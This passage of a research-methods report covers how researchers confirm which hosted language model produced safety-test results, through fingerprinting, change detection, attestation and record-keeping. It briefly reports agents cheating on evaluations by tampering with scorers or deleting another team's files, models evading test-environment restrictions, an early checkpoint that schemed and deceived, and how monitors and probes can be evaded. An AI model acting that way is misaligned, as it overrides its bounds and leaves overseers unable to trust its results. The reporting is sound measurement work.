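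GPT-5.6 Sol's elite effect fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over five weeks under the same model name, but the change is not significant at name level. The effect also varied within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half of the requests to 0.42 in the second, a difference nearly as large as the five-week drop. Facchini interprets this as instability in the model rather than drift. Without the split into halves, the drop could easily have been mistaken for a change by OpenAI.

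The exception is Claude Fable 5.1, whose elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88. This change holds up at name level, unlike any of the year-long changes in GPT-4.1. In euros the gap nearly doubled, from €36,709 to about €71,000. Cohen's *d* rose less because the amounts also became more spread out. One amount, €420,000, made up 4.7 per cent of the answers in September and 28.2 per cent in October.

The speed of the October run also changed oddly. The first 5 of the 25 repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took only 18, so requests went through about ten times as fast in the later part. Anthropic's servers may have been handling them differently, though there is no documented change to how this model was served in those weeks. Version drift is a possible cause because Anthropic's guarantee does not cover routing or sampling. With one replicate per model, Facchini cannot say whether the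 rise was a lasting change or an unusually large run-to-run difference. A third run of the same 5,400 requests on another day would have helped tell these apart.

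## Tests of which model is answering

Facchini's large audit did not settle whether Claude Fable 5.1 had changed. Cheaper checks exist for researchers who only want to know whether an endpoint (the address a harness sends requests to) still leads to the model tested earlier. Most compare new answers with stored ones and need no help from the provider.

Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish two uses of such checks. One is to determine whether the endpoint serves model A or model B. A method for this should ignore small differences, because model A on another chip is still model A. The other is to determine whether model A has changed since March, which requires detecting small differences. A method that reliably tells GPT-5.5 from a Claude model will typically miss a change in how OpenAI serves `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

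### Comparing stored answers with fresh ones

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The researcher sends each prompt several times at temperature 1, stores the answers, and later repeats the requests with the same settings. If nothing has changed, a stored answer should resemble a fresh one as closely as two stored answers resemble each other.

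To measure resemblance, Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which their tokens match. With *k* for that count, the test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = mean *k*(stored, stored′) + mean *k*(fresh, fresh′) − 2 × mean *k*(stored, fresh)

where no answer is compared with itself. The value stays near zero if the two sets come from the same distribution and grows as they move apart. To get a p-value, the researcher pools the answers, shuffles them into two new sets and recomputes the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

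Suppose a model names a colour ten times in March and answers "blue" nine times and "red" once. In September it answers "blue" six times and "red" four times. The statistic is 0.80 + 0.47 − 2 × 0.58, or about 0.11. Randomly shuffling the twenty answers between the two months gives a value at least that large 30 per cent of the time, so the apparent shift is no evidence that the model changed, and ten answers to one prompt are too few to tell.

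Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten answers, each up to 50 tokens long, to each of 25 prompts. In simulations with downloadable models, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 per cent). The alterations were quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning on one subject can change answers on an unrelated one.

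In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so they could generate the reference answers themselves. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the answers from its Llama-3 8B differed from the reference answers about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed.

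### Identifying a model from short answers

A failed equality test shows that two sets of answers differ, but not which model produced the new ones. LLMmap, an early method for identifying the model, distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy using eight specially written queries, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. Later methods use everyday questions, which are harder for a provider to recognise as a test.

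Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models to name a bird, a smell, a poet and so on in one word. There were 96 questions, and Parikh used eight answers to each as a model's profile. Given new answers from an unknown endpoint, the method scores every profiled model *m* as

score(*m*) = Σ log [(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

and picks the highest. The sum runs over the new answers. For each one, *n* is how often model *m* gave that answer in its profile, *N* is the number of profile answers to the question, and *V* is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. Suppose *V* is 20 and one model named "petrichor" as a smell in six of its eight answers. A new "petrichor" contributes log 0.61 to that model's score and log 0.01 to the score of a model that never gave the answer, so this one word favours the first model by 61 to 1.

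With forty answers, the test identified the right model 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent by chance. In October 2026 Parikh used all 96 questions to audit 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. The claimed model was the best match for 92 of the endpoints, and the audit cost $7.20.

| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of claimed model | Parikh's conclusion |
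|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 of 94 | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably the claimed model with reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The evidence on Maverick is strong because two other checks support the one-word answers. When the model behind the endpoint was asked its name, two of its three answers were Gemma 4. The token counts billed for three test messages also matched Gemma 4's exactly, whereas Llama 4 Maverick splits the same messages into fewer tokens. On the day of the audit, ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick let OpenRouter choose the host, and four came back with the Gemma endpoint's token counts. A safety team that tested Maverick that way could have recorded a mixture of two companies' models. The provider replied that it was serving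 Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and found that 22 differed significantly from the rest. Eighteen of those still matched the claimed model best, so an endpoint can serve the model it claims to and still behave differently from other hosts of that model.

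The method always picks one of the profiled models, so it would identify an unfamiliar model as the one it most resembles. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) instead tests whether a model is the one it is claimed to be, and accepts the claim if the answers are close enough to a reference. Across 165 models, using tasks such as naming a random number in four languages, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent. At that threshold, it wrongly rejects 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepts the same share of false ones. It would wrongly reject about seven of 96 endpoints that serve the model they claim to, so a single rejection needs support from a second kind of evidence, such as the token counts in the Maverick case.

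### Detecting small changes

Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These carry more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. They average each candidate token's log probability over an earlier and a later period, then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. On deliberately altered small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

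They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which included `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, one of the names whose `system_fingerprint` codes later proved so unstable. No provider confirmed any of the changes the researchers asked about, so nobody knows how many were real. The method also has a narrow reach, since only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Anthropic returned none in March 2025, according to a survey by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

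A newer method needs only the text. At temperature 0, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time, but for some prompts two tokens are almost tied, and rounding can put either one ahead. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives only one of the two answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, find such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. They store 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collect three fresh answers to each. One prompt would not be enough, because when two answers are equally likely, three fresh ones from an unchanged model all agree a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), which would look like a broken tie.

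Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a 14-billion-parameter model, a clear case of product drift.

These tied prompts differ from model to model, so researchers have to find new ones for each. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts for every model. Each run sends 800 short requests, and the software compares the responses with a stored baseline and accumulates evidence across runs. On a server the researchers controlled, the software detected a change of model, version, serving software or quantization on the next run, but it needed 18 runs to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it detected version drift in an endpoint hosted by Parasail,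 which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

### A worked example with a fixed probe set

In this invented example, a team will spend two weeks sending 500 harmful requests to a hosted model and wants to know whether the model stays the same throughout. The team writes 20 probe questions with one-word answers and asks each ten times, which makes 200 requests per probe run. To compare two runs on one question, it adds up the absolute differences between each answer's share in the two runs and halves the total. If the model answers "robin" seven times and "eagle" three times in one run, and gives each answer five times in the other, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The distance between the runs is the average over the 20 questions.

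In the week before the experiment, the team makes one reference run and 20 more at various hours, covering both quiet and busy periods. The distances of these 20 runs from the reference range from 0.08 to 0.15, and the team uses the largest as its threshold. If the endpoint stays unchanged, the next run's distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21, so it has about a one in 21 chance of exceeding the threshold. Over three checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 3 in 23, or 13 per cent. The team therefore repeats any run that exceeds the threshold. The chance that two runs in a row both exceed it without a change in the endpoint is about one in 231, provided that they are far enough apart not to fall in the same busy hour.

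| Time of probe run | Distance from reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful request | 0.11 | Below threshold |
| After 250 requests | 0.13 | Below threshold |
| After 500 requests | 0.24, then 0.23 on repeating | Above threshold |

The probes passed both before and after the first 250 answers, so the team can report that those answers came from one configuration, as far as the probes can detect. The change came somewhere in the second half, so those answers may come from two configurations. Probing every 50 requests would have left fewer answers in doubt and let the team stop sooner.

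The choice of probes also determines which changes a test can detect. New weights will probably change some answers to questions about birds, but a new filter for dangerous requests, such as the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, will not. A refusal study therefore needs some probes that are borderline requests, which the current safeguards block only some of the time.

### Noise, hidden prompts and evasion

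A disagreement threshold set during quiet hours will be too low for busy ones. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tried to use language models on shared endpoints as judges and could not get readings stable enough to begin their main experiment. According to Parikh, identical requests repeated the next day agreed at a rate of only 0.78. Zhu and Zhang then ran a model themselves with batch-independent operations, the remedy Thinking Machines had proposed. This helped only while the server was quiet. Under simultaneous requests, disagreement rose 8.4-fold, back to the level of the shared endpoints.

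System prompts, the text a provider adds before the user's message, cause another kind of false alarm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added three system prompts to each of five models without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues' test reported a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, and for three of the models, a system prompt of a single space was enough. Wang and colleagues' own test, which records which of several equivalent tools (such as three calendar programs) a model chooses, gave a false alarm in one of the 15 cases. They count the ten reports as errors because the weights were the same, but a researcher who studies refusals would want to know about a hidden system prompt.

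The number of input tokens billed can reveal hidden text added to a prompt. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, which suggests that Grok 4.7 received a long hidden prefix. The absence of extra tokens is weaker evidence that no text was added, because five models gave the correct current date when the user had not supplied it and the bill showed no extra tokens.

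Tests can miss subtle quantization. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of full-precision models from that of 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. They also ran Gao and colleagues' test, which had a power below 20 per cent against 8-bit versions of smaller models. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. A pass therefore means only that the test found no difference on those prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof that a model is being served faithfully.

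A provider that recognises the probes can also send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend two sets of probes, a public one that lets others repeat the check and a private one that changes over time. If the public probes show no change while the private ones do, the provider may have adapted to the public set. Wang and colleagues tried this kind of evasion by training a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed on the 48 probes used in training but failed on 12 new ones. Most researchers who repeat an experiment worry about routine maintenance rather than deceit, so public probes are probably enough for them.

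### Signed attestation and cryptographic proofs

Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or secretly alter. In Ristea and Mavroudis's scheme, the provider loads the weights and serving software into this area, and the hardware produces a signed report that identifies them. The report also authenticates a key that signs each answer. A researcher who stores the report with the results can compare it with a later one without seeing the weights. If both reports identify the same weights and software, the same configuration produced both sets of answers. The report would identify the exact version of a hosted model, as a commit hash does for code and the model's name does not.

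The report covers only what the provider loads into the sealed area, so a safety filter that runs elsewhere could change without affecting it. It also doesn't show whether the model is safe. The researcher has to trust the hardware maker instead of taking the provider's word, and Ristea and Mavroudis add that the scheme fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Cai and colleagues note that outsiders also need open serving software and a published hash of the weights to check the report against.

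Cai and colleagues regarded adoption by providers, rather than speed, as the main barrier. When they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100 processor, the sealed mode reduced total output by under 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, although the first token took 16 per cent longer to arrive. In May 2026 Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that the key-management infrastructure needed for attested AI services at commercial scale did not yet exist.

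Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The provider attaches a proof that a particular set of weights produced the answer, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. This takes much more computation. Chauvin and colleagues, in their paper on log probabilities, report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also uses proofs and aims to keep the extra computation small enough for honest providers to accept.

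## Why a safety finding needs an exact model identity

Checking which model is answering takes time and money. A researcher could avoid the trouble by reporting a result for "Gemini" or "Claude" and saying no more about it. The case against doing that runs as follows:

1. A safety finding describes how one configuration behaved in a test.
2. Configurations with similar names can differ a great deal in safety-relevant behaviour.
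3. A family name such as "Gemini" does not tell readers which configuration the researcher tested.
4. Readers who have only the family name therefore cannot repeat the test, and cannot assume that the result holds for the model they use.

A model name can refer to several configurations, which may misbehave at different rates. If a researcher measures the rate for one configuration without specifying which, a reader who uses another can infer only that its rate lies somewhere between the lowest and highest in the set. An exact identity solves this problem by narrowing the set to one configuration. Evidence that the rates hardly differ would also solve it, so the argument for an exact identity holds only where the differences are large or unknown.

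### How much similar names differ

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, publishes safety results release by release. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

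| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Someone who reads that "Gemini" cheats in 8 per cent of runs may be using a Gemini model that cheats nearly eight times as often. "Gemini 4" is also too vague, because cheating rates within that generation range from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. The margins of error are wide. The margin for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it is uncertain whether it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon, but the difference between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for any plausible margin of error to explain.

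Models with similar names sometimes behave alike, but nobody can know this from the names alone. The two GPT-6.2 models have almost the same cheating rate and similar results on Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical misuse (1.4 and 2.3 per cent of attacks succeed) and biological misuse (2.9 and 3.3 per cent). A good score on one behaviour also does not carry over to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

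The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder quotes AISI as saying that cheating depends substantially on the techniques used in training, "including alignment training, and not just raw capability", which could explain why models of similar ability can differ so much. GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the full sequence of each model's reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. If the monitor misses more of one model's methods than another's, the comparison between models will also be inaccurate.

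Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco tested 15 models with multi-turn attacks, and the success rate ranged from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent across models. When it switched on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and changed nothing else, the success rate fell by 44.83 percentage points. That is more than half the gap between the most and least resistant models, so a result for "Grok 4.1 Fast" means little unless the report states whether reasoning mode was on.

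Findings about remedies also need an exact model identity. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without a warning against cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to. The 1,518 recorded attempts amount to one per model, task and prompt, so one extra case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points, and some of the four increases may be chance. The average reduction is more reliable, but a company that adopts the prompt needs to know how the prompt affects its own model.

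### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's two most capable lines of models show why weights alone don't identify what a researcher tested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic gave them different names because their safeguards differ, according to a footnote in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic continued this arrangement in November with the models announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

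For some purposes, a finding about Mythos 5 carries over to Fable 5. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the older Claude Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable 5 would show a similar level because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for deception during ordinary work, where Fable 5's classifiers seldom intervene. It is weaker for cooperation with misuse, which the assessment also covers, because the classifiers are designed to intervene in those cases.

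Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but differ in how much they can help with cyberattacks. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, whereas the company says Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model at the time. The statement "This model cannot help with a cyberattack" would thus be roughly true of Fable 5 and false of Mythos 5. For the Fable 5 test, Anthropic set the classifiers to block flagged requests. Most users never encounter this setup, because in normal use Opus 4.8 answers those requests. The test also did not include attempts to get around the safeguards.

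This setting can change a result considerably. In an invented example, a team sends 500 harmful requests to Fable 5, and the classifiers flag 400 of them. Fable 5 handles the other 100 itself and refuses 60 of them. If Opus 4.8 receives the flagged requests, it refuses 360 of them.

| What the team counts | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the requests that Fable 5 answered | 60 of 100 | 60% |
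| All requests, with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged ones | 420 of 500 | 84% |
| All requests, with every block counted as a refusal | 460 of 500 | 92% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. Fable 5 refuses 60 per cent of the requests that its classifiers let through, a member of the public would see a refusal rate of 84 per cent, and the version with blocking has a rate of 92 per cent. If a paper reports any of these as "Fable 5's refusal rate", its readers have to guess which one it means. Anthropic's statement that the fallback occurs in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions gives an average for ordinary use, so it doesn't apply to a safety experiment, which consists largely of the requests that the classifiers look for.

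The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are not enough to identify which safeguards are on. At launch, Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards in place. The announcement calls this access to Fable 5 in one passage and to Mythos 5 in another. For the cybersecurity partners, Mythos 5 meant a model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Ristea and Mavroudis list such account-specific arrangements among the ordinary causes of unstable references, along with trial versions served to only some users. As a result, two researchers can request the same model name on the same day and get different configurations.

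A short label can avoid most of this confusion. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 "set to max effort with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". This label gives the model, the reasoning effort and the fallback model. It would still need a date, because Anthropic added a new classifier within weeks.

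### Models that evaluators tested and the public never received

Developers often give outside evaluators a training checkpoint before a release and then go on training, so the evaluators' findings apply to weights that customers never use. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes one such case. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that an early checkpoint schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. It wrote that the checkpoint had followed harmful instructions in its system prompt too readily, and that it had largely fixed this underlying fault.

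"Apollo found that Claude Opus 4 deceives its users" would be misleading, because Apollo tested earlier weights than those released under that name. The finding is still useful as evidence of what a training run can produce, but repeating the test on the released version would have shown how much the later training helped. A released model may also fail a test that an earlier checkpoint passed, because further training can change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change, as it did in Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

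After Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, readers mistook one version's score for another's. Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That version took second place. The version Meta released for download had different weights, and when the ranking's operators added it, it came in at about 32nd place. Meta's announcement had mentioned that the high score belonged to an experimental chat version, but most people associated the score with "Llama 4 Maverick", and developers who chose the model for its rank got a different version from the one that had placed second.

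Mistaking one version of a model for another would be worse in a safety test than in Chatbot Arena, which measures what people like. A developer could submit a cautious version for evaluation and release a more permissive one under the same product name. If nobody asked for the exact version, the developer could do this without lying. An evaluator can guard against this by repeating a small part of the test on the released model.

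### Properties of a whole class of models

Some properties do not depend on the exact model. If nearly all current models cheat on cybersecurity tasks, "frontier models sometimes cheat" is a useful finding that will probably hold for the next few releases. This is the most serious objection to requiring an exact model identity, and Facchini has built a theory around it, called evidence anchoring. The theory is about how long results stay usable for audits that hold somebody to account, such as a bias audit that a company shows to a regulator. Facchini defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period during which it accurately describes what the audited identifier returns.

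The answer depends on where the property resides and on who controls changes to the model. A property can reside in one specific model, like a flaw that no other model has, or in a whole class of models, like a bias they share because they learned from similar data. Control can lie with the organisation that has to answer for the system or with a third party. For a class-wide property in a model that a provider controls, Facchini puts forward four propositions:

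- **Class persistence.** If the models of a class share a property, it survives when the provider swaps one of them for another.
- **Object-bound expiry.** Evidence about one specific model expires through version drift and product drift, whether or not the property itself persists.
- **Unobservable expiry.** When somebody else controls the model, the evidence can expire without any sign in the audit or in the model's answers. The organisation and its regulator therefore cannot know when this happens, and providers have no duty to warn them.
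- **Misanchored accountability.** An organisation that relies on such an audit is answering for a model it does not control, with evidence about a model that may no longer be in use. Auditing the whole class, or holding the provider accountable, would repair this.

The audit of start-up founders supports class persistence. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. In October 2026 Facchini also tried six different pitches on each of six models. The advantage appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from one model. Facchini had fixed the expected direction before collecting the October data, so this is a stricter test than the comparisons over time. However, the size of the advantage differed between old models and their successors, and in one case the advantage moved from the amount of money to the decision whether to invest at all.

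Facchini accepts that a measured number applies to only one model, even when the direction of the result holds for the whole class, so the theory is a weaker objection than it first appears. Safety decisions often depend on the number. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both sometimes cheat, but a company could reasonably give one of them unsupervised access to its files and not the other.

Claims about a whole class of models also depend on exact identities. Researchers learn that a property is general by finding it in many models, so they need to know that those models were different. If two names led to the same weights, or a host had substituted one model for another, the sample would be smaller than it looked. The 16 runs in Facchini's audit covered ten models, all of which showed the bias. Even if those ten were a random sample of all models, up to 26 per cent of models could still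 lack the bias, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Kouremetis found one exception among 22 models. A regulator that audits a class should therefore expect an occasional release that does not fit.

Users can sometimes see that evidence has expired, so the proposition about unobservable expiry seems too strong. A served-model string can reveal a substitution, and behavioural tests such as Gao and colleagues' can reveal some unannounced changes, although users have to look for them and may miss a small change. Facchini's argument about announcements is better supported. Notice periods in the providers' documents ranged from zero to six months, the providers could edit those documents at any time, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider missed its own deadline.

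### When outsiders cannot establish the identity

Outsiders often cannot establish a model's exact identity, because the weights are secret and the provider may not disclose its filters or routing. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a case in which even unlimited testing would not reveal a change. A provider changes its configuration, then tunes the new one until it gives the old answers to every question an auditor is likely to ask. The provider considers the result the same system, not a substitute. Treating findings as worthless without a complete identity would mean discarding nearly every published result on a hosted model.

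The argument does not require that much. In the notation above, each detail a researcher reports removes some candidates from *N*, and a smaller set is more useful to readers. "Gemini 3.8 Flash" is far more informative than "Gemini". The exact identifier with the host, the settings and the dates is more informative still, and takes a few lines to report.

When some details of a model remain unknown, a researcher can make a narrower claim. Facchini did this for GPT-4.1 by reporting a change in the outputs, not in the model. Such a claim is less useful than one about a known set of weights because it gives no firm basis for predicting future answers, but readers can see how far to rely on it. Providers could remove much of the remaining doubt, and Facchini proposes requiring them to mark every response with the model version that produced it.

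Repeating a safety experiment requires the test items as well as the exact model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. An outside researcher who knew every detail of Gemini 3.8 Flash's configuration still could not rerun the cheating test, and could only check whether a similar test gave a similar result.

### Products and snapshots

Most people use chatbots through an app, where the company decides which model answers. If the question is whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers, for example, testing the app is more relevant than testing a dated snapshot that only programmers use, because the app includes the filters, system prompt and rerouting that teenagers will encounter. On this view, insisting on exact versions draws attention away from what affects the public.

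Researchers have good reason to test AI products, and probably test them too little. A product has more parts than a model snapshot, and any of them can change in the week after the test, so a finding about a product needs a date and a description of the version at least as much as a finding about a snapshot does.

The case of xAI's chatbot Grok shows why a safety finding needs an exact model identity. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that in late December 2025 reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the fault. They could see the harm without knowing the exact model version, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy. An outside tester who gets no such images today therefore cannot tell whether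 xAI repaired the model, added a filter or replaced the model, and has little idea whether the fault could return.

### Rules that rely on dated tests

Lawmakers usually write rules for broad types of system so that the rules still apply when the technology changes, but a test covers one version of a system on one day. Three sets of rules deal with this mismatch differently.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The main measure is the impact ratio, the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool, but not which language model, if any, the tool calls.

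Auditors normally work from records of past decisions, which can come from more than one model. Suppose a tool assesses 100 men and 100 women in the first half of a year and selects 50 men and 45 women, an impact ratio of 0.90. The provider then replaces the model, and in the second half the tool selects 50 men and 30 women from the same number of applicants, a ratio of 0.60. An audit of the whole year gives 0.75, which describes neither model and makes the current one look fairer than it is.

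Facchini's experience suggests that such evidence can go out of date within a year. Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, providers had retired two by the following September, and a host had withdrawn another from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available but gave a different pattern of results. This is indirect evidence about New York, because the test concerned investors rather than a commercial hiring tool, and many hiring tools do not depend on a hosted language model. For those that do, Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes. The proposal would need a rule about which changes count, because otherwise the constant small adjustments to serving software would trigger endless audits. Providers would also need to announce changes so that employers know when a new audit is due. A yearly audit with an extra one after each change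 of model would be a workable compromise.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the law more loosely as a duty to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". This approach fits the need for exact model identity better than a fixed schedule does, because the evidence is renewed when the model changes.

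The weak point is the word "substantially". The Act sets no threshold for it, but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is big enough. Two companies could therefore make the same change and disagree about whether they must publish a report. The Act also defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, which suggests that lawmakers had the weights in mind. When Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 without changing the weights, it changed how the product handled cybersecurity requests, but it is doubtful that this counted as a substantial modification under the Act. A developer that loosened a classifier, which would be more worrying, could also argue that it had not substantially modified its model.

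The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes furthest towards treating safeguards as part of a model's identity. Providers can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report describes the versions on the market, including how their safeguards differ, so Fable and Mythos would appear as separate versions of one model. Signatories have to update the report when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computation per answer. Even without such a change, signatories generally have to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

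The EU uses a much cruder measure when another company modifies a model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in the same month, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Computation is easy to count but a poor guide to behaviour, because fine-tuning on a small dataset uses a tiny fraction of the original computation and can still change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. A modified model may therefore need new tests even if the law treats it as the old one.

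The code also comes with a form for documenting evidence of a model's authenticity. The suggested evidence for downloadable files is a secure hash, which anyone can use to confirm that they have the same weights. For a hosted service, it is the endpoint's web address, but a provider can change everything served at an address without changing the address.

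## What the record of a safety experiment should contain

Almost everything that helps to identify a hosted model passes through the harness during the test and is easy to save then. Recovering it a year later can be impossible, as Facchini found when reconstructing the first wave's unlogged model names from program code and billing records. For three of the models, the billed input tokens matched Facchini's own count to within a few per cent, but no billing record survived for GPT-4.1.

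### The model under test

Each field below answers a question that a later reader is likely to have.

| Field | Later question |
|---|---|
| Requested identifier | What do I send to repeat the test? |
| Served-model string | Which snapshot answered? |
| Provider and access route | Whose servers ran the model, and through which interface? |
| Time of each call | Did the answer come before or after a known change or fault? |
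| System prompt | What standing instructions did the researcher send? |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | How random were the answers, and how long could the model reason? |
| Safety-filter status | Did the model refuse, or did a filter block the request? |
| Tools | What was an agent able to do? |
| Harness and task version | Has the test itself changed? |
| Dataset hash | Did both tests use the same items? |
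| Raw output | Would another scorer give the same label? |
| Errors and retries | Did failed requests distort the score? |

A harness should save both the requested identifier and the served-model string, even when they match. Shared formats sometimes keep only one. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common file format for evaluation results. Its converter for logs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, can replace `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` with `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. The new name is more exact, but a reader who sees only that field cannot tell that the researcher requested an alias.

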